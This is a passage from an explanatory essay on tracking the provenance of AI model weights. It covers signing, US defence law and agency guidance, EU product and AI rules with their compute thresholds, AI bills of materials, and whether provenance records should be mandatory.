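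If Deskside signs through Sigstore, it has no long-lived key to transfer, but Corvane must take over the accounts and internet domain behind Deskside's signing identity. If Corvane lets the domain lapse, then, as with abandoned names on the model hubs, a stranger could register it, create the same email address and sign as Deskside.

Corvane should then sign the files itself and keep the older signatures beside its own. Its signature shows only that Corvane held these files on a certain date and stands behind them. Deskside's signature shows who released them and when, evidence Corvane would need if a competitor later claimed to have made the model first. Replacing the older signatures would do to Deskside's history what the makers of Kestrel did to Larch's.

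### American defence contracts

A government can demand from every supplier what Corvane has to negotiate for. The US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gives the defence department 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses, covering threats such as model tampering, malicious code in model files and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the department, and its definition of AI explicitly includes model weights.

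Both sections bind the department first. The act requires it to write provenance rules, and a contractor has to comply only once the department writes the framework into its purchasing rules or a contract. Congress left the technical details to officials, so the act doesn't specify which files a contractor should hash or sign.

Section 1532 is blunter, ordering the department to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and restricting contractors from using it in defence work. Enforcing such a ban depends on knowing a model's lineage, because a contractor can easily avoid a model called DeepSeek but may not know that a model with an American name started from DeepSeek's weights. Cursor's launch shows how easily a product announcement can omit the parent model, although the parent in that case was Kimi, which a different company developed.

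Guidance from the security agencies is more specific but is not binding. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from four other countries recommend using signatures and checksums to confirm where each model file came from and that it is intact. They also recommend storing the hashes of each release somewhere tamper-proof and inspecting imported models in an isolated environment before using them. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), from many of the same agencies, recommends signed datasets and an append-only record of changes to them. Deskside could follow all of this guidance with free tools, and a bank could require it to do so in their contract.

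### European product rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, binds companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must take due care when they use other people's components, including free ones, and must draw up a machine-readable list of at least the product's top-level components.

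The regulation wasn't written with weights in mind. If Deskside sold an app with its model inside, the model would seem to count as a component. But the regulation defines software as "computer code", and a lawyer could argue that a table of numbers isn't code. A top-level list might name Tam's file but not Larch. The manufacturer has to show the list to the authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it. A chat service that banks reach entirely over the internet may fall outside the regulation.

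Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has required providers of new general-purpose models to document how they trained them, including where the data came from. Somebody who modifies such a model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating modifiers as providers if they used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

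For the 15-trillion-token version of Heron, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If Deskside fine-tuned on 100 million tokens of support tickets, it used about 4.2 × 10¹⁹, or one fifty-thousandth of that. Deskside therefore takes on no provider's duties, and neither does Tam, whose quantization involved no training. By Robinson's figures, Cursor's training used three times as much computing as the base model's, or nine times the threshold, so Cursor would count as a provider of Composer 2 in the EU.

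The one-third compute threshold is a poor test for provenance, because adding a backdoor takes very little computing and a recipient most needs to know about Tam's and Deskside's steps. The threshold is sensible for deciding who should write long technical documents.

The most useful European text on this is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Its documentation form has one field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, where available, and another for any earlier models the provider modified to make this one. Those two answers take up about two lines and would have identified Composer 2's parent model on launch day.

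### Bills of materials for AI

The component list that the Cyber Resilience Act requires is a software bill of materials. The two main formats for these now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0 in 2024.

In CycloneDX, Deskside would list its model as a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and hash. The pedigree section would name Tam's copy as the model's ancestor, and Tam's own document would name Larch's copy. A model card inside the document would record the model's design, training datasets, test results and known limits. Another section can describe the steps that produced the file, including Tam's compiler settings. SPDX holds much the same information, but as a network of linked items in which the model is "trained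 on" one dataset and "tested on" another. It also has fields for training settings, energy use and safety risk.

Most of these fields are optional. A bill that reads "Deskside Chat Model, version 3" can be valid even though Corvane would learn almost nothing from it. Deskside also fills in the bill itself, and a validation program won't catch the omission if it leaves out Tam. A buyer should insist that the bill include the hash and the parent, require a signature over the whole document, and check the claimed parent with a lineage test. If the bill later proves false, Corvane still has a signed statement to sue over.

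### Should records be compulsory?

One argument for making them compulsory is that a voluntary approach hasn't worked, either for signatures at software registries or for the build details of GGUF files. This is largely because Tam does the work of keeping a record, while Deskside, Corvane and the banks get the benefit. Delay also loses information, because nobody can reconstruct a compiler setting or an importance matrix that Tam threw away two years ago.

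Small developers can fairly object to compulsory paperwork. Tam is a volunteer who earns nothing from his copies. If publishing one meant a legal form, a risk assessment and possible liability for mistakes, he would probably stop, and only large companies with compliance departments would still publish. The forged drug pedigrees suggest a further objection, that compulsory paperwork burdens honest people while dishonest people make it up. The White House budget office accepted an argument like the first in January 2026, when it withdrew a rule that made federal software suppliers attest to secure development practices. It called the rule burdensome and let each agency decide what to ask for. Congress and the FDA handled the same problem in medicines by giving small pharmacies extra years to comply.

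Much of the objection depends on what the record contains. A program can record the hashes of the input and output, the parent model's name, and its own version and settings without Tam's help. llama.cpp could add these details whenever it quantizes a model, and Hugging Face could refuse uploads that lack them. The computation required is trivial. Risk assessments and summaries of training data take judgement and hours of work, so volunteers should be exempt from those.

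Legal duties would do most good at the point of sale. Deskside charges banks for Heron's answers and will charge Corvane for the weights, so it can afford to sign a statement of which model it started from. Requiring that statement wouldn't stop a determined liar, but it would make the lie a breach of law as well as of contract. It would also give Deskside a commercial reason to prefer uploaders who keep records, which might change Tam's habits more than a regulation addressed to him would.
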